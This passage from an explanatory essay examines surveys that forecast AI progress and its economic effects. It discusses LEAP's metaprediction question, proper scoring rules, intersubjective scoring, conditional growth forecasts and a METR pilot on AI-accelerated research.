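The economists' lower average for rapid progress may not mean that they are more skeptical than other experts, because the public's average was also lower in the economic survey, at 18% compared with 26% in LEAP. The gap was 8 or 9 points for both experts and the public, which suggests that something about the surveys themselves mattered, such as their timing, their wording or the time people spent on them.

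In both surveys, the public gave rapid progress a higher chance than experts or economists did, even though the public's other LEAP forecasts were mostly lower. This may be because people who have no idea tend to give each scenario about a one-third chance. If 30% of the public did so and the rest answered like LEAP's experts, the public's average for rapid progress would be 26%, which is the figure LEAP found.

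Differences are much larger when one group works at a leading AI company. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

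The 91% is the share of staff who expect such a discovery to be possible, which is different from a 91% probability. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might reasonably say they expected it.

In the same survey, more than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. Both groups could be right, because AI may be able to do most of a programmer's job long before it can do most of a nurse's. The question about Nobel-level discoveries is a better test of whether the groups disagree, because everyone was forecasting the same thing.

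Anthropic's staff may know more than the public about where AI is heading because they work with it every day and some have seen the company's unreleased models. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees have financial and personal reasons to believe in its success. The survey cannot show how much each of these factors matters.

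LEAP's industry experts do not stand out in the same way, but they are a more varied group. Only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and they answered about a year earlier. Even if those 20 had been as optimistic as Anthropic's staff, the group's median might have looked ordinary.

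## Asking what a future panel will say

At the end of 2030, anyone will be able to look up the best FrontierMath score, but no official record will show whether AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid. LEAP's organizers therefore asked participants to predict what percentage of LEAP's panelists will choose each scenario as the best match. This kind of forecast, about what other people will say, is called a metaprediction.

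Once the panelists have chosen, FRI can score the forecasts against their choices. If 15% of the panel chooses "rapid", a forecast of 20% will score better than one of 40%.

The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI at first published this number as a probability, but someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress may have good reason to expect a quite different share of the panel to choose "rapid". Their best answer depends partly on how FRI scores the forecasts.

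### How FRI scores forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Murphy and colleagues use three such rules, one for each form of answer, and lower scores are better in all three.

For the probability of an event, they use the Brier score, (p − o)². Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 23% but reports p has an expected score of:

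0.23 × (1 − p)² + 0.77 × p² = (p − 0.23)² + 0.177

Only the squared term depends on the reported probability p, and it is smallest when p is 0.23. Reporting 0.5 instead would raise the expected score from 0.177 to 0.25.

Some scoring rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, the same person's expected score would be 0.23 + 0.54p. This is lowest when p is zero, so someone who thought an event had a 23% chance would get the best expected score by forecasting 0%.

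For a point estimate x of a quantity that turns out to be y, the score is the squared error, (x − y)². Its expected value is:

expected squared error = (x − mean)² + variance

The mean and variance are those of the forecaster's own distribution, so the best answer is the mean. If the score were the absolute error, |x − y|, the best answer would be the median. Raising an answer by one point adds a point of error if the outcome is lower and removes a point if the outcome is higher, so raising it reduces the expected error until the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side.

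For quantile forecasts, overestimates and underestimates have different costs. The loss for a 25% quantile forecast x is:

- 0.25 × (y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast
- 0.75 × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

Suppose someone's 25% quantile for the share of work hours assisted by AI is 9%. If the true share is 13%, the loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If it is 5%, the loss is 0.75 × 4 = 3. Because an overestimate adds three times as much loss as an underestimate of equal size, the best forecast is the value that the outcome is three times as likely to be above as below, which is the 25% quantile. The weights are swapped for the 75% quantile and equal for the median.

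All this assumes that rewards rise steadily with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues note that big prizes for the top performers can encourage people to give extreme forecasts. Suppose 100 people all think an event has a 23% chance, and the most accurate forecaster wins the whole prize. If 99 of them report 23%, the last can report 0% and win if the event doesn't happen, which they all think is 77% likely.

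### From a belief to a share of the panel

Bouchard illustrated the difficulty with the question of what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted since the forecast. Nearly all of them will agree with each other, so the percentage will be close to either 0% or 100%. Bouchard argued that forecasters should therefore answer 100% if they see a 51% chance of an eruption and 0% if they see a 49% chance, rather than giving their actual probability.

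That is the right strategy under absolute error. Under squared error, which FRI uses, the best answers are the means, 51% and 49%. If forecasters knew how FRI would score them, the predicted share would equal the probability. But the question's text does not mention squared error, and few people would think of answering 51% when they are sure the true figure will be near 0% or 100%.

A panel is also unlikely to be unanimous about something as loose as the best-matching scenario. The blogger titotal examined what follows from this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. In a version of titotal's example, a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is:

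0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, their best answer under squared error is 36%. Under absolute error it is 20%, because they think there is a 77% chance that the share will be exactly 20%.

The same arithmetic works backward. If someone who understood the question and the scoring predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", that person's own probability of rapid progress would depend on how the panel was expected to behave:

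| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

LEAP's organizers didn't ask participants how they expected the panel to behave, so the published 23% is compatible with a wide range of beliefs about AI. It could be higher than the experts' own probability of rapid progress, or lower if they expected panelists to be reluctant to choose the most dramatic option.

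An expected share is still the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will give a particular answer. If FRI picked one panelist at random in December 2030, the forecaster in titotal's example should think there is a 36% chance that this person will say "rapid". That probability depends on the forecaster's beliefs about both AI and the people judging it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

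In the critique, titotal distinguishes three questions that a reader could take the 23% to answer. With 90% of the panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, the same forecaster would answer them as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
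| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% |

The top two answers are equal only because this forecaster trusts the panel as a whole. "Rapid" would easily win with 90% of the choices but couldn't win with 20%, because the most common of three options must get at least a third.

The answers differ if the whole panel might choose the wrong scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will, however progress goes. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%. This is higher than 23% because the forecaster thinks progress will probably not be rapid, so the panel is more likely to choose "rapid" wrongly than to reject it wrongly.

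LEAP asked participants what share of a future panel would choose each scenario. But according to titotal, a footnote in LEAP's report described the question as about the panel's choice, and the main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

### How FRI corrected the report

In the first release of the report, on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. FRI's online announcement presented the figures the same way.

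Bouchard, who had already objected to the missing words "best matching", added on 20 November that the figures might not be probabilities. A candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote may have a chance of winning well above 55%. Likewise, someone who expected 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that.

Murphy at first defended calling the figures probabilities, as long as the report made clear that they referred to the best-matching scenario. After discussions between titotal and the report's organizers, FRI had changed the wording by 2 December. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI made the same correction to its announcement.

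The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't change how participants understood the question when they answered it. One participant, the superforecaster David Mathers, had thought the percentages were each scenario's chances of winning the most votes. He took his mistake as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. The question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages of the report, and titotal points out that there is no reminder after the scenarios of what participants have to predict.

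FRI's corrected description is right if participants answered the question as written, but its original description was closer to what they meant if many of them gave their own probability of each scenario instead. The published data can't show how many participants did each, so there is no reliable way to convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress.

### Why FRI asked about the panel

FRI could have asked for people's own beliefs without scoring the answers, as it did in the same round for a question about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. FRI called this question inherently subjective and told participants it would never resolve it. It asked for their true beliefs and offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

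The organizers told titotal that they wanted to be able to check the scenario forecasts. Part of the value of a long-running survey is learning which groups are accurate, and people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. In titotal's view, this justifies including some questions that FRI can score, but not leaving out the question most readers care about.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote both surveys, gave another argument using a hypothetical expert, Bob, who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario no matter what happens. We learn little from Bob's own view of AI, but his prediction of what his peers will say could still be useful, and FRI can reward him for getting it right.

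As titotal replied, a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. One person might give a 50% chance of the panel choosing "rapid" because they think progress could go either way and the panel will judge it correctly. Another might say 50% because they expect the panelists to answer at random.

Asking about other people may also make answers more honest. A commenter on titotal's post said researchers often use such questions when respondents might want to give a socially acceptable answer. An economist who privately expects rapid progress but worries about sounding naive might find it easier to predict that colleagues will say "rapid".

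Being able to score the answers is useful, but only to a degree. The panel will vote only once, in December 2030. If 15% of the panel chooses "rapid", a forecast of 20% will score well, but this won't show whether it was reasonable in 2025 to believe that rapid progress had a 23% chance. A good score may also reflect knowledge of the panelists more than knowledge of AI.

Even the makeup of the panel is uncertain. Participants read in the question that LEAP's experts were 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy experts. Among those who completed at least one of the first three surveys, only 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. Suppose 60% of computer scientists and 20% of everyone else choose "rapid" in 2030. The total would be 36% with the proportions in the question, but 29% with the actual ones.

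FRI addresses this in its rules by promising a new panel with the stated proportions if LEAP's makeup changes significantly. The expert groups have also given similar forecasts so far, so the real difference would probably be smaller than in this example.

Karger told titotal that the criticism didn't greatly affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings. This is fair, and titotal agreed that a problem with one of 18 questions doesn't discredit the rest. But few of those questions are about AI progress as a whole, and many people will read only the headline numbers, which included the 23%.

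### What titotal would ask instead

To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel, titotal suggests asking about both:

- What is the chance that progress will be slow, medium or rapid?
- What is the chance that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress is rapid, by your own estimation, what percentage of the panel will agree? (The same question would follow for the other two scenarios.)

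Participants would be less likely to confuse these questions if they saw them side by side. The first would give researchers the number the original report claimed to have. FRI could score only the second, using the Brier rule once the panel had voted.

The last question is harder to score than titotal suggests, because the score depends on which scenario each forecaster thinks came true, and FRI would have to ask all of them in 2030. A forecaster who had predicted 90% agreement for "rapid" and 60% for "moderate" could then look at the panel's votes and name whichever scenario gave the better score.

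If three questions are too many, titotal would accept dropping one of the last two. The question about what percentage of the panel will agree seems the better one to drop, because the other two answers would still show how far a forecaster expects the panel's verdict to differ from the truth.

### Scoring people when there is no right answer

No fact will show whether a panelist has voted honestly in 2030. A panelist might choose "rapid" to match an earlier forecast, or "slow" to avoid seeming gullible. Researchers have developed intersubjective scoring for such cases, in which a person's score depends on how their answers compare with other people's.

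FRI's documents are unclear about whether the scenario question uses intersubjective resolution. The question's text says that FRI will elicit "the forecasts" with an intersubjective metric, but a footnote in the report's first release says that no question in the first three rounds uses intersubjective resolution. In the discussion with Bouchard, Murphy nevertheless defended the question as an appeal to intersubjective resolution.

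These statements are consistent if they refer to different stages. FRI can score the 2025 forecasts against a simple count of the panel's choices, so the question's text classes the result as "ground truth". FRI can't check the choices in this way, so it plans to use an intersubjective method when it collects them. Murphy seems to have meant "intersubjective" in a loose sense that covers any question settled by other people's opinions.

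When the report came out, FRI was running experiments to compare methods and had not chosen one. Murphy and colleagues name two candidates, reciprocal scoring and choice matching. They also cite Dražen Prelec's 2004 paper, which introduced the Bayesian truth serum.

**Bayesian truth serum.** Each panelist would choose a scenario and also predict what share of the panel will choose each one. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest depends on how common the panelist's own choice is compared with what people predicted:

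score for a choice = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose everyone predicts 20% for "slow", 60% for "moderate" and 20% for "rapid", and the actual shares are 20%, 50% and 30%. Those who chose "rapid" get ln(30/20), or 0.41, those who chose "moderate" get ln(50/60), or −0.18, and those who chose "slow" get zero.

Giving higher scores to answers that prove more common than the panel predicted can reward honesty, because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers progress rapid will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the panel does. That person will therefore see the honest answer as the one most likely to score well.

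The theory assumes that people start with the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That is doubtful for a panel that includes both AI developers and skeptical economists. A skeptic who knows their view is unusual might expect it to be even rarer than others predict, and would then do better by voting insincerely. The reasoning is also hard to explain, so most panelists would have to trust FRI that answering honestly is in their interest.

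In **choice matching**, panelists again choose a scenario and complete a second, scorable task, such as predicting what share of the panel will choose each scenario. Each person's total combines their own score on that task with the average score of the people who chose the same scenario. Everyone considers their own predictions the best, so panelists who think that people with the same opinion make similar predictions should want to be matched with those people.

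The incentive fails if a panelist believes that people with another opinion are better forecasters. Suppose higher scores are better, both parts of the score count equally, and a panelist who believes in "rapid" expects to score 60 on the second task. If the others who choose "rapid" average 50 and those who choose "moderate" average 70, the panelist gets 55 for honestly choosing "rapid" and 65 for choosing "moderate".

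In **reciprocal scoring**, two groups forecast the same thing, and each group's members try to predict the other group's median forecast. If both groups are skilled and each expects the other to aim for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. Karger and others proposed the method in 2021, and Murphy and colleagues cite their work as evidence that similar combined expert forecasts turn out to be accurate.

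Such tests are possible only for questions that eventually have an answer. On other questions, two groups could both get excellent scores by agreeing on a wrong number, such as a widely published estimate. The method also discourages people from using what only they know. An AI company employee who has seen a powerful unreleased model has reason to ignore it when predicting the forecasts of people who haven't.

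LEAP's scenario question largely avoids this last problem because the panel will vote more than five years after the first forecasts. An employee who knew about an unreleased model in 2025 could expect the whole panel to know about it by 2030, so they would have good reason to account for it in their forecast.

### The scenario percentages in the economic survey

In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that an imagined panel will choose each scenario. This is closer to asking for the panel's most common choice than for the share of panelists who will choose each scenario. Someone who trusts the panel's overall judgment can answer with their own probabilities, even if a sizable minority of panelists will disagree.

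The difference in wording could explain part of the gap between the economists' 14% for rapid progress and the 23% from LEAP's experts. Suppose that 80% of the panel will choose whichever scenario is the best match, and 10% will choose each of the others. An economist with the average probabilities should then predict that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid":

0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 10% = 20%

The same calculation for all three scenarios gives:

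| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' average probabilities, economic survey | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Shares of a panel that these imply | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Experts' average predicted shares, LEAP | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The wording might therefore account for about two-thirds of the difference for "rapid", but hardly any of it for "slow". For the wording alone to explain the gap between 38.6% and 28%, more than a quarter of the panel would have to choose a faster scenario in a world that best matched "slow", even if nobody chose "slow" in any other world. Most of that gap must have other causes, such as the different respondents or the months between the two surveys.

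It is also possible that most LEAP participants answered with their own probabilities, as titotal suspects, and that the wording therefore made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to split one group at random and give each half a different version of the question.

### When the panel will call progress rapid

Both surveys fix the date at the end of 2030. Someone who expects the rapid scenario in 2032 and someone who thinks it will never arrive could therefore give the same answer. LEAP's eighth round, in spring 2026, included a question about when a "rapid AI progress" scenario will arrive, which could distinguish these two views. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the round mentions the question but doesn't include its wording or results.

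In the same round, FRI asked about the panel's future opinion on AGI without mixing up shares and probabilities. The question was whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This has a yes-or-no outcome, so the median expert's 80% is clearly a probability, and FRI could use the Brier score.

The year participants give for this agreement still depends on how quickly they expect the panelists to change their minds. Suppose a system that meets the definition goes on sale in 2040, but only 45% of the panel recognizes it as AGI that year, and a majority does so only in 2044. The correct answer is then 2044. A forecaster who expects this delay should give that year, and a reader who takes it as a forecast of when the technology will arrive would be four years off.

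## Forecasts that assume a scenario comes true

When economists forecast growth assuming rapid AI progress, they say what they expect from a world with very capable AI, however unlikely they think that world is. Karger and colleagues collected such conditional forecasts of the US economy for all three scenarios.

### The arithmetic of conditional forecasts

For an event A and a scenario S, the conditional probability of A is:

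P(A | S) = P(A and S) / P(S)

Suppose an economist thinks there is a 14% chance of rapid AI progress, and a 7% chance of both rapid progress and economic growth above 3.3% a year. Dividing 7% by 14% gives the economist's 50% chance that growth exceeds 3.3% if progress is rapid.

For a quantity Y, such as growth, the conditional expectation E[Y | S] is the mean of Y across only those futures in which S occurs. The overall expectation is the weighted sum of the conditional ones:

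E[Y] = P(slow) × E[Y | slow] + P(moderate) × E[Y | moderate] + P(rapid) × E[Y | rapid]

Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. It requires that exactly one of the scenarios occurs, which the "best matching" rule ensures.

### How the economic survey worked

The survey had five main steps:

1. Participants read the three scenarios and gave a probability for each.
2. They made unconditional forecasts for 2030 and 2050 of outcomes such as economic growth, unemployment and household income. For the most important outcomes they gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.
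3. They forecast the same outcomes under each scenario. They gave only medians for slow and moderate progress, but all three quantiles for rapid progress where step 2 had asked for them.
4. They estimated how six policies would change growth and employment, both in general and if AI progress is rapid. They also said which policies they supported.
5. Karger's team checked the answers for contradictions and asked experts and superforecasters to review any that looked wrong.

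Participants forecast average annual economic growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. In a rapid scenario, the most capable systems might arrive only after the growth period is over. Part of that period had also passed when the survey began in October 2025. If the economy grew by 2% in 2025, it would have to grow by about 3.6% in each of the next four years to average 3.3%.

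The policies ranged from retraining for displaced workers to a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. Economists expected the policies to have small effects on growth. The median economist thought retraining would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and basic income would add nothing. A federal job for anyone who wants one was supported by 13.7% of economists and 57.1% of the public. Participants did not assume any scenario when they said which policies they supported, so some economists who didn't support guaranteed jobs might do so if AI progress were rapid.

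Some of the checks tested whether forecasts were logically consistent. If a participant's overall forecast fell outside the range of their scenario forecasts and they didn't change it, Karger and colleagues removed that participant's forecasts for that outcome and year.

Other checks looked for unusual answers, such as growth above 30% a year, or a forecast that faster AI progress would lower an outcome that more than 85% of participants thought it would raise. They catch typing errors, but they may also push people with unusual opinions toward the majority, even though participants could keep their answers. After the revisions and removals, the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

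Another check compared each overall forecast with the weighted sum of the scenario forecasts. As worded in the paper's appendix, it flagged an answer only if the two differed by more than five times the overall forecast. A forecast that 61% of adults would be in the labor force would have failed only if the two figures differed by more than 305 percentage points, which is impossible.

### What participants expect from rapid progress

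The median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year to 2030 overall, and 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. The survey's main measure of employment is the labor force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the beginning of 2025. The median forecasts were:

| Group | Growth 2025–2029: overall | If rapid | Growth 2045–2049: overall | If rapid | Participation in 2050: overall | If rapid |
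|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The AI experts are the survey's AI company employees and policy researchers. The paper's abstract gives growth of "around 4%" under rapid progress. That figure is the 2050 median for these experts and the economists together.

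Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% shortens the time an economy takes to double from 28 years to 20. Karger and colleagues estimate that, if AI progress were rapid, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than under the economists' overall forecast. Even so, 3.5% is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and far below the 30% that some researchers have discussed for advanced AI.

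In their written explanations, economists often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. Some thought rapid AI progress could reduce growth by causing social unrest or driving many people out of work.

The forecasts under rapid progress are also much less certain. These are the medians of each group's 10% and 90% quantiles for growth in 2045–2049:

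| Group | 10% quantile if rapid | 90% quantile if rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.5% | 7.1% |

The economists' range for growth to 2030 was 1.2% to 5.5%. Their pooled forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress is even wider, with a median of 55% and 80% of the probability between about 45% and 65%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the labor force, and a government that planned only for the median would be unprepared.

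### Do the forecasts add up?

The economists' average probability for rapid progress was 14%. If growth is 3.3% in that scenario and 2.5% overall, the law of total expectation gives the average x for the other two scenarios:

0.14 × 3.3% + 0.86 × x = 2.5%

So x is about 2.4%. The economists' medians were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress. The average of these, weighted by the scenarios' average probabilities of 38.6% and 47.4%, is 2.3%, which is close to x.

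The possibility of rapid progress adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall growth forecast, because the scenario is unlikely and would have a modest effect on growth.

However, the law applies to means, and participants gave medians. Imagine a forecaster who is certain that the economy will grow by 10% a year if AI progress is rapid and by 2% otherwise. If the chance of rapid progress is 14%, the mean is 3.1%:

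0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2% = 3.1%

The forecaster's median is only 2%, because growth is 2% in 86% of the possible futures. It would still be 2% if growth under rapid progress were 30%, so the forecaster could report 2% overall and 30% for rapid progress without contradiction. An economist whose median is 2.5% may still see some chance of explosive growth, although the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario show that few expect it even then.

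Medians follow a weaker rule, which Karger and colleagues enforced. The overall median has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians. This rule allows small mismatches. For participation in 2050, for example, the weighted sum of the economists' scenario medians is 57.6%, while their overall median is 58.3%. Both numbers can be right, especially since each median can come from a different economist.

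### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Economists who forecast different growth may disagree mainly about how capable AI will be or about what it will do to the economy. Governments would want to know which, because better tests of AI could help settle only the question about capability.

Karger and colleagues answer this by splitting the variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts. Their appendix explains the method with two imaginary forecasters:

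| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise.

The method first pools the two forecasts, which gives a 25% chance of rapid progress. Mean growth is 7.6% in that scenario and 2.24% otherwise. The 7.6% figure is closer to A's forecast because A considers rapid progress four times as likely as B does. The gap between the two means accounts for 89% of the total variance, and variation within the scenarios accounts for the other 11%.

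Each of these shares then splits into individual uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. The table compares the example with the economists' real forecasts:

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
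| Uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A and B disagree more about AI than about its effects (11% compared with 3%). The economists disagree far more about the effects. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario will occur.

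A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast overall growth of 2.6% to 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group forecast slightly lower growth than the second, 3.3% compared with 3.5%.

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than from either kind of disagreement. The two uncertainty rows total about 84%, whereas Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty made up about half of the variance across LEAP's questions. Forecasters of economic growth can all start from the same decades of data, which probably keeps their central estimates close together.

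### Would other scenarios give another answer?

Tom Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham thinks forecasters differ mainly in how fast they expect AI to improve, rather than in how quickly they expect companies to adopt it or how well they think it can replace people's work.

The choice of scenarios could affect whether economists' disagreement appears to be about AI progress or about economics. The decomposition has only two scenarios. Karger and colleagues had to combine slow and moderate progress because they had asked for quantiles only for the rapid scenario. This may be a problem because economists disagree most about the probability of slow progress. The middle half of their estimates runs from 16.8% to 60%, compared with 6.7% to 20% for rapid progress. Combining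 the scenarios makes a dispute about whether progress will be slow or moderate look like a dispute about economics.

A rough calculation suggests this makes little difference. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. One gives the scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives them 17%, 63% and 20%. Their overall means are 2.3% and 2.6%, so their disagreement about AI adds about 0.03 to the variance. The total variance of the economists' growth forecasts is 2.2, so disagreement about AI accounts for about 1% of it. That is more than the published 0.3% but far below 16.1%.

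The breadth of the rapid scenario is a more serious problem, because it includes both AI that only just qualifies and AI that can do all human work, which could have very different effects. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and reduce workers' share of income.

Imagine two economists who agree completely about the economics. Both expect growth of 3% if AI barely reaches the rapid scenario and 20% if it can do all work. Assuming that progress is rapid, one sees a 5% chance that AI can do all work and the other sees a 50% chance. Their mean forecasts for the rapid scenario are then:

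0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.9%

0.50 × 3% + 0.50 × 20% = 11.5%

They disagree only about AI, but the decomposition would count the whole difference as disagreement about its effects.

About 23% of economists in the survey forecast economic growth of at least 5% to 2030 under rapid progress. Their median forecast was that labor force participation would fall to 46.6% by 2050 in that scenario, compared with 58% among the other economists. The first group may have different views of how the economy works, or may have pictured much more capable AI.

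Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different kinds of AI, but they think the effect was limited. Participants who departed from the scenario text in their explanations usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that they imagined a similar mix of abilities, but they could still have imagined very different levels of ability.

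Participants may also find it hard to take the most extreme possibilities seriously. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Cunningham now thinks this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. If a specialist took two years to consider the possibility seriously, some participants may have read about AI that surpasses the best human minds and imagined something much less capable, such as a better chatbot.

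The method also excludes some of the people whose forecasts depend most on the scenario. To work out a person's forecast for slow or moderate progress, Karger and colleagues subtracted the rapid part from the overall forecast. If someone considers rapid progress fairly likely and expects it to change growth a lot, but gives a narrow overall range, the subtraction can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. The researchers removed these cases, which made up 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts according to the main text and 6% to 16% according to an appendix table.

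The finding therefore holds for the scenarios as the economists understood them, but it doesn't refute Cunningham. To test both views, researchers could add a scenario in which AI can do all human work. If economists gave similar growth forecasts for that scenario but assigned it very different probabilities, Cunningham would be right about the most important case.

### A pilot survey on faster AI research

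In August 2025, METR published the results of a smaller pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, about a different scenario in which AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI forecasting or technical AI research, and 10 superforecasters. They estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, and what would follow if it did.

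The researchers defined "three times as fast" using effective compute, which combines the computation that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation as an old one, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. More precisely, the growth between two models is how many times the old model's computation developers would have needed to match the new model using the old algorithms, if they had about three months to adapt those algorithms.

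The acceleration counts as threefold if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. This is a demanding standard because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold every year during those six years, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require it to grow a thousandfold each year.

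It can be hard to say whether two very different models perform equally well, since a test that challenges one may be trivial for the other. The definition therefore relies on an imaginary panel of experts who compare the models' economic value.

The median expert gave a 20% chance to a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups then forecast the same event under several assumptions about AI's abilities. Assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were nearly equal, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

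The superforecasters' answers also give some indication of how likely they thought the scenario was. If someone gives the acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if the scenario comes true, they can consistently give the scenario a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%. With a higher probability, the scenario alone would contribute more than 8% to the overall figure.

By the same logic, assuming an event that forecasters already expect can't change their other forecasts much. Participants also considered high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027, and both groups thought they would learn little from them. If someone is 90% sure of a high score and gives the acceleration a 20% chance, assuming the high score can raise that chance to at most 22% (20/90).

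METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That seems too strong for such a small sample, and the forecasters' agreement disappeared when they instead assumed that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

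The groups were even further apart on the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups' estimates rose by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the experts' estimates remained many times higher.

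Participants' explanations in the pilot suggest that the experts and superforecasters understood the condition differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical limits and human intervention. Like the economic survey, the pilot seems to show that people disagree more about the effects of advanced AI than about whether it will arrive, but at least some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts comes from different assumptions about what AI would be able to do after the acceleration.

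METR describes the results as only suggestive. Some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two participants could change a median considerably. The experts were also not typical AI researchers, since all had some experience forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

### Forecasts that may never face a test

The forecasts for rapid progress, the most dramatic scenario, matter most to governments but are the least likely to be tested. If the economists' average probability of 14% for that scenario is right, there is an 86% chance that it won't happen and that these forecasts can never be checked.

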